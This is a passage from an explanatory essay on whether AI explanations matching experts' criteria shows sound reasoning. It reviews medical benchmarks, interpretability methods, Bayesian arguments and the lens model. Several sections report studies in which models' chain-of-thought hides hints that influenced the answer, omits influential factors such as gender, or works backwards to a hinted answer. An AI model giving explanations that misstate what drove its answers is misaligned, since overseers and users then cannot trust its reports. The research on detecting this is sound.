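Havaldar and colleagues infer that medical reasoning is harder for the models, but the lists of criteria also differ in how easy they are to match. One criterion for emotions is whether the overall tone is pleasant or unpleasant, which almost any explanation will mention. The sepsis criteria contain precise thresholds and combinations of signs, and some of the surgical landmarks aren't visible in every image.

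The scores also depend on which model marks the explanations. On the surgical task, GPT-5.2-Pro came last of the six models when GPT-5-mini was the marker, but first and second when Havaldar and colleagues repeated the task with two other markers. They still concluded that the rankings were largely consistent.

### Expert-like explanations for wrong answers

Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between how well models' explanations aligned with experts' criteria and how accurate their answers were. In the supernova task, GPT-5-mini's explanations scored 0.89 with the simplest prompt, but it identified the right type of object only 19% of the time. One would expect a link if the experts' criteria are the right ones and the explanations describe how the models reached their predictions.

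They conclude that expert alignment is a separate quality that accuracy doesn't capture. That is possible, but there are less flattering interpretations. The explanations may not describe what produced the answers, or the models may cite the right criteria but apply them badly. For example, many objects in the sky brighten quickly and then fade, so an explanation can mention this pattern and still name the wrong object.

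The expert criteria may also concern a different outcome from the one the test measures. In the cardiac arrest task, a patient is labeled at risk if at least three vital signs leave their normal range within the same two minutes, whether or not the heart stops. The expert criteria are for cardiac arrest itself and include being male, which may be of little use in predicting that label.

The test could also have missed a weak correlation between alignment and accuracy. With 100 cases per task, it had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2. On sepsis, most models were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so there was little above-chance accuracy for alignment to predict.

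### Who wrote the experts' list?

OpenAI's o3 model wrote the first draft of the T-FIX criteria by searching the literature and proposing a list for each task, with citations. Experts then removed mistakes, added what was missing and made sure that their peers would accept the result. They left about 90% of the draft unchanged. Havaldar and colleagues describe expert review as optional for anyone adding a new field.

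The experts may have changed the draft so little because it was good. A literature search also draws on more knowledge than one professor has, and Havaldar and colleagues chose it partly to avoid relying on one person's view. The result may be a better list of textbook rules than an expert would write unaided.

But it is weaker evidence about how experts think. People find it easier to approve a sensible item than to notice a missing one, and an expert who reads "raised lactate" on a draft will agree that it matters even if it doesn't affect their own decisions. Accepting a description takes less self-knowledge than producing one, as with Reilly and Doherty's students, who could recognise their own weights on a chart.

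Having a model draft the criteria also makes the standard less independent of the models under test. The models that proposed the criteria, wrote the explanations and marked them probably learned from overlapping text. If a medical textbook overstates the importance of some sign, the error can enter the criteria, the explanation and the marking, and the explanation will score highly. The experts are the only check outside the models, and they probably read the same textbook. Asking them to write their own list before they see the draft would at least show how much of their agreement with it comes from having seen it.

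### What a combined standard hides

Most benchmarks reduce several experts' reports to one standard. *MedPAIR* averages the labels, counting high relevance as 1, low as 0.5 and irrelevant as 0, although it calls this a majority vote. If one trainee considers a sentence critical and two consider it irrelevant, it counts as irrelevant. If one considers it critical and the other two give it low relevance, it counts as highly relevant, even though the majority rated it low. The dissenting trainee may have been careless, or may have been the only one to notice an important clue. After the researchers discarded labels from trainees who answered incorrectly, an average of only about two trainees per question remained, so one trainee's opinion often determined the result.

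Even a true majority vote can produce a standard that matches none of the experts. If three physicians all rely on fever, but the first also uses lactate, the second blood pressure and the third breathing rate, only fever gets a majority. A model that uses fever alone would then match the standard without reasoning like any of the three. A model that uses fever and lactate would lose marks, even though the first physician uses the same two signs.

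T-FIX settles disagreements earlier, by asking the expert for criteria that the whole field would accept. The criteria have no weights, so a model gets as much credit for citing a minor one as for citing the main one. This matters because Harries's doctors could agree that family history was important while giving it almost no weight.

Averaging does have a real advantage, which is that it reduces individual mistakes. Suppose each expert's stated weight for a factor equals the correct weight plus an error that all experts share and an independent error of their own. If the two errors have variances σ²ₛ and σ²ᵢ, the average of n experts has an error variance of:

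σ²ₛ + σ²ᵢ ÷ n

If both variances are 1, moving from one expert to ten reduces the total from 2 to 1.1. Adding ninety more only reduces it to 1.01, because all the experts share the remaining error.

People who explain their judgements with the same theory are likely to make the same errors. Doctors agreed more closely on the weights they said they used than on the weights they actually used, so a panel's consensus can make its knowledge look more reliable than it is. When Reed and colleagues asked students about catching a ball at eye level, most gave the same wrong answer. If the majority answer had been used as the scoring standard, a model that correctly described the angle of gaze would have been marked wrong.

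Saporta and colleagues' second group of radiologists is a good way to find out how much individual experts differ, but it can't reveal a mistake that both groups learned in training. Finding such a mistake requires evidence other than experts' opinions, such as what later happened to the patients.

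## Whether the explanation describes the model

An agreement score compares experts' reports with an explanation, so an evaluator can use it to learn about the model only if the explanation describes the model accurately. Like an expert's report, the explanation may leave out a factor that influenced the output or cite one that had no effect.

Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility from the text alone, but judging its faithfulness requires examining the model, because faithfulness depends on how the explanation relates to the model. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist can verify what an explanation states but not why the model produced it. It concludes that testing faithfulness requires an *intervention*, in which researchers change something in the input, or inside the model while it runs, and see whether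 the output changes as the explanation implies.

Expert readers are a poor substitute for this. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists with at least ten years of experience compared pairs of explanations for 50 patient episodes. When they judged which explanation was more faithful, they could also see the analyses of the model behind each one. Their judgments had a kappa of −0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They hardly agreed on the quality of the reasoning either (0.04), so the pairs may have been hard to tell apart.

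### Scores for parts of the input

*Feature attribution* gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, run the model on altered versions of a case and infer the scores from how the output changes. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) point out in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* that when parts of the input are correlated, several sets of scores can fit these changes equally well.

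Suppose a model's risk score is twice the patient's fever, and the altered cases always raise fever and heart rate by the same amount. An explanation that gives fever a weight of 2 and heart rate a weight of 0 then fits the results as well as one that gives each a weight of 1. A physician would prefer the second explanation, but only the first is true. Researchers can find out which is true by changing fever alone, which is easier with a model than with a doctor. However, the altered patient may be unlike any real one, and the model may respond unusually.

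Other attribution methods use *gradients*, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly. Gradients can miss important inputs. If a fever has already pushed a risk score to its maximum, a slightly higher fever doesn't raise the score, so the gradient is zero even though removing the fever would lower the score.

### Concepts inside the model

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a human concept, such as infection, in a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. For example, a sepsis model might carry information about a patient's sex that has no effect on its prediction. A probe can also fail to detect a concept that the model stores in a form the probe cannot read.

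*Sparse autoencoders* break a model's internal activity into many separate features without needing a list of concepts in advance. People or language models then name each feature based on the inputs that activate it. These names are interpretations, so a feature labelled "fever" might respond to any abnormally high number, and an evaluator who relied on the label would see a match with physicians' reasoning that isn't there.

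Changing a model's internal representations can show whether it uses a concept. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a test on its language model Claude. Asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, Claude answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step. Anthropic cautioned that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it showed might be an artefact of the tools.

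### Explanations learned from people

Language models' written explanations easily match the reasons experts give because the models learn from text containing those reasons. A model can learn what physicians say about sepsis separately from learning to predict it. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves similarly, by applying theories they share with everyone around them.

In the best-known example, Anthropic examined how Claude calculates 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. Two paths inside the model work in parallel. One estimates the total as about 92, and the other works out the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

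Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. Claude is not the only model with an unusual method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a coiled-spring shape. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices.

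A maths teacher would give Claude's explanation full marks because it describes a correct method, but the model used a different one. The example shows that an explanation can perfectly match what experts say they do even when the model works quite differently. It doesn't show how often this happens, and a model that writes out a sum step by step may well follow the schoolbook method.

In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) measured both plausibility and faithfulness. They asked four language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to pick out the words that supported the answer. People had marked the supporting words in the same reviews. For comparison, the researchers also used *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), an attribution method that traces the output score back through the network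 to individual words.

On the English reviews, three of the models agreed moderately well with people, with kappas between 0.53 and 0.60, while the fourth scored 0.32 to 0.35. LRP showed almost no agreement with people. Brandl and Eberle then masked the selected words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell, since removing words that matter should lower it. By this test, the models' own explanations were about as faithful as LRP's, although they agreed with people much more closely.

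The words that people had chosen did about as well in the masking test, even though those people had never seen the models. "Terrible" is strong evidence of a negative review for almost any reader, so masking it will affect most models. On such an easy task, human reasons can be a decent guess at what a model uses. But LRP often gave its highest scores to words in the researchers' instructions, which people could not mark. Some of its disagreement with people may therefore accurately show that the model depended on the wording of the question.

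### What written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write a *chain of thought* before they answer, the nearest equivalent to an expert thinking aloud. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can affect the answer, because the model processes its own earlier words as it continues.

Anthropic found that Claude's explanations only sometimes matched its internal activity. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, its explanation sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When it was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

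Researchers usually test written reasoning by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. They then count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint in cases where it changed the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used this test on two leading models of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

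Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, but apparently less often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) looked for models that answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% for one production model, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. This test detects only biases strong enough to produce a contradiction, so the true rate of unfaithful reasoning may be higher.

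In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test with the same six types of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model family and training method predicted them better than model size did. Models acknowledged hints from a supposed user only 53.9% of the time.

A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An evaluator who scores only the final answer against experts' criteria would therefore miss many influences that the model had acknowledged in its reasoning. Young thinks models suppress these acknowledgements, but final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

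The percentages are uncertain. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. It is often debatable whether a passing mention of a hint counts as admitting its influence.

The difficulty of the task probably matters too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to reach the answer, and other work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. If difficulty does matter, the reasoning should be a better guide to how a model does a hard calculation than to how it makes a diagnosis it can reach at once from a familiar pattern.

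### Removing facts from a patient's case

Tests with hints check whether a model mentions something it shouldn't have used. An evaluator comparing a model with physicians also needs to know whether the ordinary medical facts in the model's explanation affected its answer.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a general method for this in *Walk the Talk?*. They begin with a question about two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials and cited the candidates' skills, personal traits and age. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model again preferred the woman, now the 54-year-old, in 70% of trials. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

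The method compares two numbers for each concept in a question. The *causal effect* measures how far the model's answers shift when another language model rewrites the question to change or remove the concept:

effect = Σ p′(y) × ln[p′(y) ÷ p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, p′(y) is its probability after the change, and the sum covers all the answers. If there are several changed versions, the method takes the average. An effect of 0 means the probabilities stayed the same. If a model's answers shift from 80% A and 20% B to an even split, the effect is 0.22.

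The other number is the proportion of explanations that imply the concept was influential. *Causal concept faithfulness* is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with large effects.

This closely resembles Harries's comparison of the weights doctors said they used with the weights they actually used. Matton and colleagues applied their method to 30 questions from medical licensing exams, removing one concept at a time and collecting 50 responses to each version.

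| Model | Faithfulness | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models. The doctors' correlations were higher, at just under 0.70, but the doctors rated each factor's importance, which is different from mentioning it in an explanation.

One question concerned long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, denied being underweight and refused further fluids. The options included two kinds of psychological care. Claude's explanations always mentioned her vital signs and nearly always mentioned her refusal of treatment, but these had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10. Her mental state on arrival (alert and oriented) had an effect of 0.32, but no explanation mentioned it. A physician who read about the low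 blood pressure and the refusal of treatment would have had little reason to suspect an omission.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) used a simpler test on 150 exam questions and six models. Each model answered the question and named up to five clinical concepts as important to its answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer, so they concluded that most of the cited concepts were not causally necessary.

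The models may still have used the other 76.7%. If a case contains four signs of the same disease, a model may use all of them and still reach the same diagnosis without one. The same redundancy could explain why cited concepts made a difference less often for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). Removing one concept is less likely to change the answer in a clear case, where other evidence supports it, than in an uncertain one.

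The 23.3% also doesn't show that those concepts mattered. When Bolla and colleagues only reworded the questions, the six models changed their answers about 22% of the time on average, so some of the changes after a removal may have been due to the new wording. In their worked example of a newborn with a heart defect, they also count "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" as causal, but the printed case mentions neither, so it is unclear what they removed. Matton and colleagues' method is better here because it measures shifts in probability over many responses. It too can fail when concepts are correlated, because it changes only one at a time.

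### Asking a model what influenced it

An evaluator can also ask a model why it gave an answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested this on eleven frontier models. Each model answered general-knowledge questions that came with a user's suggestion, and had to end its response with a line stating what its answer relied on.

The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. The suggestion counted as influential if the model had adopted it and gave that answer at most once without it. It counted as non-influential if the model had rejected it or gave the same answer at least three times without it. They scored the models by *balanced accuracy*:

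balanced accuracy = (share of influential suggestions acknowledged + share of non-influential suggestions not credited) ÷ 2

A model scores 0.50 if it always credits the user or never does. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but it also acknowledged 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its score was (0.55 + (1 − 0.23)) ÷ 2 = 0.66.

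Training helped a great deal. Zhou and colleagues corrected the final line of responses from four smaller open models to match the measured influence. After training on these examples, the models scored between 0.85 and 0.90. A simple rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion scores 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion by themselves. Unlike the rule, the trained models could also tell whether a matching suggestion had influenced the answer. But training on user suggestions alone made the models worse at reporting the influence of other sources, such as retrieved documents.

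In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models to report their weights, as Morris and colleagues had asked home renters to do. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. One agent, Macbeth, chose between flats, and another, Thor, between refrigerators. The researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each agent, and showed the models 50 of the agent's choices but never the weights. They then estimated the weights each model used from new choices it made, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute.

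| Correlation between stated and used weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on self-reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate self-reports for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| For weights the researchers had not instilled, before training on self-reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| For weights the researchers had not instilled, after that training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Because the weights were random, nobody could guess them from what people usually want. Macbeth, for example, might prefer small flats with low ceilings. Models not trained on Macbeth's choices gave weights that barely correlated with the weights the trained models used (0.10 and −0.01). The trained models' reports therefore contained information about how they chose. A comparison with physicians lacks this safeguard, because a model that repeats the textbook may give the same answer as one that reports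 its own weights.

How the models do it is an open question, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later retrieves without monitoring its decision. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) provides some evidence against such a fixed self-description, since its trained models' explanations changed with their behaviour even though the training examples stayed the same.

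Other evidence is mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a similar comparison between people and outside observers. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models were no better at identifying the randomness setting used for their own output than for other models' output. Like people, models may report some influences accurately and others badly, so an evaluator would have to test the kind of report being compared with the experts' accounts.

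### Explanations that are exact by construction

Some methods avoid the problem by making the explanation part of the computation. Lobet and Chiaromonte built image classifiers that multiply each pixel by a coefficient and add up the results. The coefficients are the explanation, and they accurately show how the final sum was produced. But a neural network computes the coefficients, and how it does so is hard to interpret. In one version, the classifier was very accurate while its coefficients picked out the relevant shapes barely better than chance. The network had apparently reached an answer early and then produced coefficients that added up to it.

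An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of a patient's factors that guarantees the model's decision, whatever the values of the other factors. Suppose a model scores fever as 2 points and a fast heart rate and fast breathing as 1 point each, and flags anyone with at least 3 points. For a patient with all three signs, fever and a fast heart rate are an abductive explanation, because together they score 3 points whether or not the patient is breathing fast, and neither is enough alone.

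An algorithm can find such a set by starting with all the patient's factors and removing them one at a time. If removing a factor means the decision could change, the algorithm puts it back. The result may depend on the order in which factors are removed. In this example, fever and breathing are also enough, so the patient has two abductive explanations, both correct.

In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) use these explanations to compare models with clinicians. They define *critical symptoms* as a combination that is enough for clinicians to make a positive diagnosis. Under their strict definition, the model's reasoning is aligned with the clinicians' only if every abductive explanation for the patient contains the critical symptoms. They also suggest a looser definition, which requires only one such explanation. If clinicians regarded fever with a fast heart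 rate as critical, the model above would pass the looser test but fail the strict one, because its other explanation leaves out heart rate.

Three simple classifiers were tested under the strict definition, and all of them correctly gave a positive diagnosis in every critical case. On breast cancer data, however, the best-aligned model met the definition in only about 14% of these cases. On heart disease data, the best-aligned model met it in more than 94%.

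These figures describe the models exactly, but no clinician supplied the critical symptoms. Sonna and Grastien found them by searching the training data for combinations that never occurred in a patient with a negative diagnosis, and they acknowledge that such rules need careful validation. The heart disease rule covers only 37 patients, so it may be a coincidence. The breast cancer rule seems to be backwards. It treats a low value for concave points, meaning cell nuclei with fairly smooth outlines, as part of a combination sufficient for cancer, but irregular nuclei are the usual warning sign. Perhaps someone reversed the labels when preparing the data.

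The algorithm can't detect such a mistake, because it checks only whether the model depends on a given rule. Rules from real clinicians would probably make better medical sense, but they would still be self-reports. If a clinician sincerely named a symptom that never affects their diagnoses, the algorithm would accurately measure whether the model relies on that symptom, but it wouldn't detect the clinician's error.

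## How much agreement should change one's mind

Agreement with experts is evidence that a model is sound only to the extent that sound models are more likely than unsound ones to agree. If nearly every model would have passed the comparison, an evaluator learns very little from a pass, however high the score.

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much agreement should change one's mind. It uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5.

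odds of soundness after agreement = odds before × P(agreement | sound) ÷ P(agreement | unsound)

P(agreement | sound) is the probability that a sound model agrees with the experts, and P(agreement | unsound) is the probability that an unsound one does. The *likelihood ratio* is the first divided by the second. When a model agrees with the experts, a ratio of 4 multiplies the odds that it is sound by 4, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

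### Two comparisons from the same starting point

Suppose 600 of 1,000 models are sound, so an evaluator who picks one at random starts with a 0.6 probability that it is sound. In one kind of comparison, researchers check the experts' reports against the experts' own judgements and against outcomes, and test the explanation by intervening on the model. In another, a language model writes an explanation and a marker scores it against textbook criteria. The percentages below are invented.

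| | Checked reports, faithful explanation | Written explanation, textbook criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models that agree | 80% (480) | 90% (540) |
| Unsound models that agree | 20% (80) | 80% (320) |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.125 |
| Probability that a model that agrees is sound | 480 ÷ 560 = 0.86 | 540 ÷ 860 = 0.63 |

Sound models do better in the second comparison, yet passing it is worth much less, because most unsound models can give textbook reasons too.

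In practice, evaluators rarely know these percentages, because estimating the second one requires models that are known to be unsound. Bang and colleagues had such a model because they planted the shortcut themselves. The most important pixel in an image was 14 times as likely to lie on the digit for the model without the shortcut as for the model with it. T-FIX scores, by contrast, had no consistent link with accuracy. This suggests a ratio near 1, although accuracy on ordinary test cases is not the same as soundness.

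The ratio also depends on the ways a model is likely to be unsound. Suppose half the unsound models rely on something experts would find absurd, such as which hospital a patient is in, and agree with experts only 10% of the time. The other half rely on something experts endorse but that is useless for the purpose, such as antibiotic orders in an early warning system, and agree 90% of the time. Overall, 50% of unsound models agree with experts. If 80% of sound models do, the ratio is 1.6, and agreement raises the probability that a model is sound from 0.6 to 0.71. Nine in ten of the unsound models that pass are of the second kind. Checking for agreement therefore removes most models that use shortcuts experts would find absurd, but few that use shortcuts experts would endorse.

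### When the model has copied the report

Bayes' rule also applies to a single factor. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds (1 to 1) that fast breathing is a reliable sign of sepsis in the hospital that will use the model. Experts say it matters, and they are twice as likely to say so if it is reliable as if it isn't. The model also uses it, and is three times as likely to do so if it is reliable as if it isn't.

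If the experts' errors and the model's errors are independent, the ratios multiply, and the odds become 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, a probability of 0.86. But if the model uses breathing only because it learned from text in which experts recommend it, it would have used that factor whether or not the experts were right. Its agreement then adds no evidence beyond the experts' testimony, so its ratio is 1, the odds stay at 2, and the probability is 0.67.

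Even a moderate chance that a model copied the experts makes its agreement with them much weaker evidence. A model that learns on its own might use reliable factors 60% of the time and unreliable ones 20% of the time, a ratio of 3. If there is a 50% chance that it simply copied the experts, these figures become 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The ratio falls to 1.33, and the combined odds fall from 6 to 2.67, not far above the odds of 2 without the model's agreement.

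A model can copy physicians even if it was never trained on medical texts. It can learn their mistakes from labels they supplied for its training data, and it can learn what clinicians already suspected from traces in hospital records. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and is about as independent of human experts as a model gets, so when one of its concepts matches something players say, copying can't be the reason.

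Several experts can also repeat the same source, as Harries's doctors may have done when they stated their weights. Three reports that each have a likelihood ratio of 2 multiply the odds by 8 if the doctors' errors are independent, but by only 2 if all three doctors are repeating the same guideline.

Experts are also useful as a check on data because their errors are independent of the data's errors. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model, studied by Caruana and colleagues, meant to set priorities for pneumonia care. The model learned that asthma lowered the risk of readmission to hospital. Patients with asthma are actually at greater risk, but they had received better care. Physicians knew about the danger from a source other than the dataset, so their knowledge could correct it.

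### Matching the report and matching the outcome

Even an independent, honest report may describe the world only roughly. The *lens model*, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, helps to show what follows from that. It uses two regressions on the same factors. One predicts the outcome, such as whether a patient develops sepsis, and the other predicts the judgements of a person, or here of an AI model. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

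rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between judgements and outcomes.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high if the judge weights the factors as the outcome does.
- Rₑ is predictability, or how well a weighted sum of the factors predicts the outcome.
- Rₛ is consistency, or how well a weighted sum of the factors reproduces the judgements.
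- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It can differ from zero if the judge uses a valid factor that the researchers left out, or uses the listed ones in a non-linear way.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected these figures for 259 tasks from 78 papers. Achievement averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, predictability 0.79 and consistency 0.80. A regression fitted to a person's own judgements would on average have done better than the person, with a correlation of 0.64, because it applies the same weights every time. C averaged only 0.05, but it was 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or assess the factors themselves and 0.03 where researchers supplied the values. This suggests that people in the first group were using information the researchers had not recorded.

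The experts' stated weights don't appear anywhere in the equation. They help an evaluator only if they resemble the outcome's weights, and a model can be closer to the outcome than the report is. Take four uncorrelated factors on the same scale. The match between two sets of weights a and b is then:

match = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

| | Weights of the four factors | Match with report | Match with outcome (G) |
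|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Experts' report | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Model A | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Model B | 0.55, 0.4, 0.05, 0 | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| Model C | 0.1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

For example, the match between model A and the outcome is 0.29 ÷ √(0.26 × 0.42) = 0.88. As Harries's doctors typically did, the experts here spread the weight too evenly and give some to a factor that has no bearing on the outcome. Model A gets a perfect agreement score because it repeats their mistake, while model B gets a lower score even though it is almost exactly right.

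Model C has the same agreement score as model B but relies mostly on the irrelevant factor. If the outcome's predictability is 0.79, as in the average task, and the models apply their weights with perfect consistency, achievement is 0.69 for model A, 0.79 for model B and 0.39 for model C. A model with an agreement of 0.85 with this report could match the outcome anywhere from 0.49 to almost 1. The range narrows as agreement rises, until at perfect agreement the model is exactly as good as the report. An evaluator with no data on outcomes might therefore reasonably choose model A, since its weights are at least no worse than the experts' report, but an evaluator with such data would have no reason to.

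The outcome's weights also have to reflect the conditions in which people will use the model, so an antibiotic order should count for little in an early warning system.

A high value of G also doesn't show that two judges reach their judgments in the same way. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, a recent paper on the lens model, criticizes this line of research for shifting its focus from how people adjust to their surroundings to how accurate they end up being. This matters less for judging soundness than it does in psychology.

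### The case against plausibility

So far agreement has counted as evidence about a model. Developers also use it to choose between explanation methods. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin and colleagues (2023) argue that developers of explainable AI (XAI) should stop doing this. The practice is common. In a review they cite of 312 papers that introduced new explanation methods, 181 included a quantitative evaluation, and 68 of those used plausibility, more than used any other criterion.

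For the sake of argument, Jin and colleagues assume that the explanations are reasonably faithful. They make three main objections:

- People can understand an implausible explanation. If a classifier calls an insect a bee because of the flower it is sitting on, a heat map with the caption "flower" makes the reason perfectly clear, although no entomologist would accept it.
- Plausibility doesn't measure transparency. Once the explanation is fixed, its match with human reasons depends only on those reasons, and its faithfulness depends only on the model.
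- Plausible explanations make people trust individual predictions, including wrong ones. A plausible explanation of a wrong prediction is what they call a *misleading explanation*.

They support the third objection with a theorem about people working with AI. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases and a doctor in 70%, and the doctor either accepts the model's answer or relies on their own judgement. If the explanations are just as plausible for wrong answers as for right ones, the doctor will accept both equally often. If the doctor accepts 80% of the model's answers, the pair is right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 78% of cases. This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it cannot exceed the higher one.

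Suppose instead that the doctor accepts 90% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The accepted right answers make up 72% of all cases. The doctor decides the remaining 20% of cases alone and gets 70% of those right, which adds 14%. Together they get 86% right, more than either would alone. Judging answers by plausibility can produce this result only if right answers tend to be more plausible than wrong ones, which means plausibility has a likelihood ratio for correctness above 1.

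The theorem assumes that the doctor's own judgment is equally accurate in the cases where they accept the model's answer and the cases where they keep their own. Real doctors might defer to the model mainly when they are unsure, and could then be more accurate than the model even if its explanations were useless. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only the simplest kind of collaboration.

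Evidence that people trust a model more when its explanation seems plausible comes from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded 25 brain tumours on scans with a model's help. The surgeons rated how well the model's heat map matched their own clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 out of 10 when their final decision agreed with the model's and 3.82 when it didn't. Agreement may partly explain the higher ratings, since a surgeon who already agrees with a prediction will tend to see more sense in its heat map. The analysis adjusted for how easy each scan was, but not for this possibility.

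Jin and colleagues also compared 16 explanation methods on the same tumour-grading task. Methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. One would expect this if a method that draws its heat maps closer to the tumour does so for right and wrong predictions alike. But the methods also differed in faithfulness, so the comparison can't show that the same pattern would hold among faithful methods.

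Their objection is narrower than their title suggests. They argue that choosing a more plausible explanation method for a fixed model does not improve the model. But they accept that plausibility can be useful when the method is fixed and the model is trained, since training may teach the model better features. They also accept using plausibility to verify decisions, provided that it tracks whether the decisions are correct. Their earlier work on two medical tasks found no detectable difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions. In another study, on brain tumours, plausibility correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4 with the probability the model gave to the right answer.

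### Do explanations look better when the model is right?

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested that condition on a large scale. They trained two models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH): a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. They then applied both to new X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were wrong, so a warning sign would have been valuable.

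The measure of plausibility was the share of the heat map inside the chest, divided by the chest's share of the image. Its AUC for separating correct findings from wrong ones was 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi for the convolutional network, and between 0.52 and 0.54 at every site for the transformer. The models' own confidence did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.69.

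Some of these results can be converted into likelihood ratios. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reported findings were wrong. Among the half with the most plausible heat maps, 50.3% were wrong, a ratio of about 1.3 in favour of a finding being correct. Among the half with the highest confidence, 42.1% were wrong, a ratio of about 1.8. At the NIH, findings in the half with the most plausible heat maps were slightly less likely to be correct than findings overall, with a ratio of 0.95.

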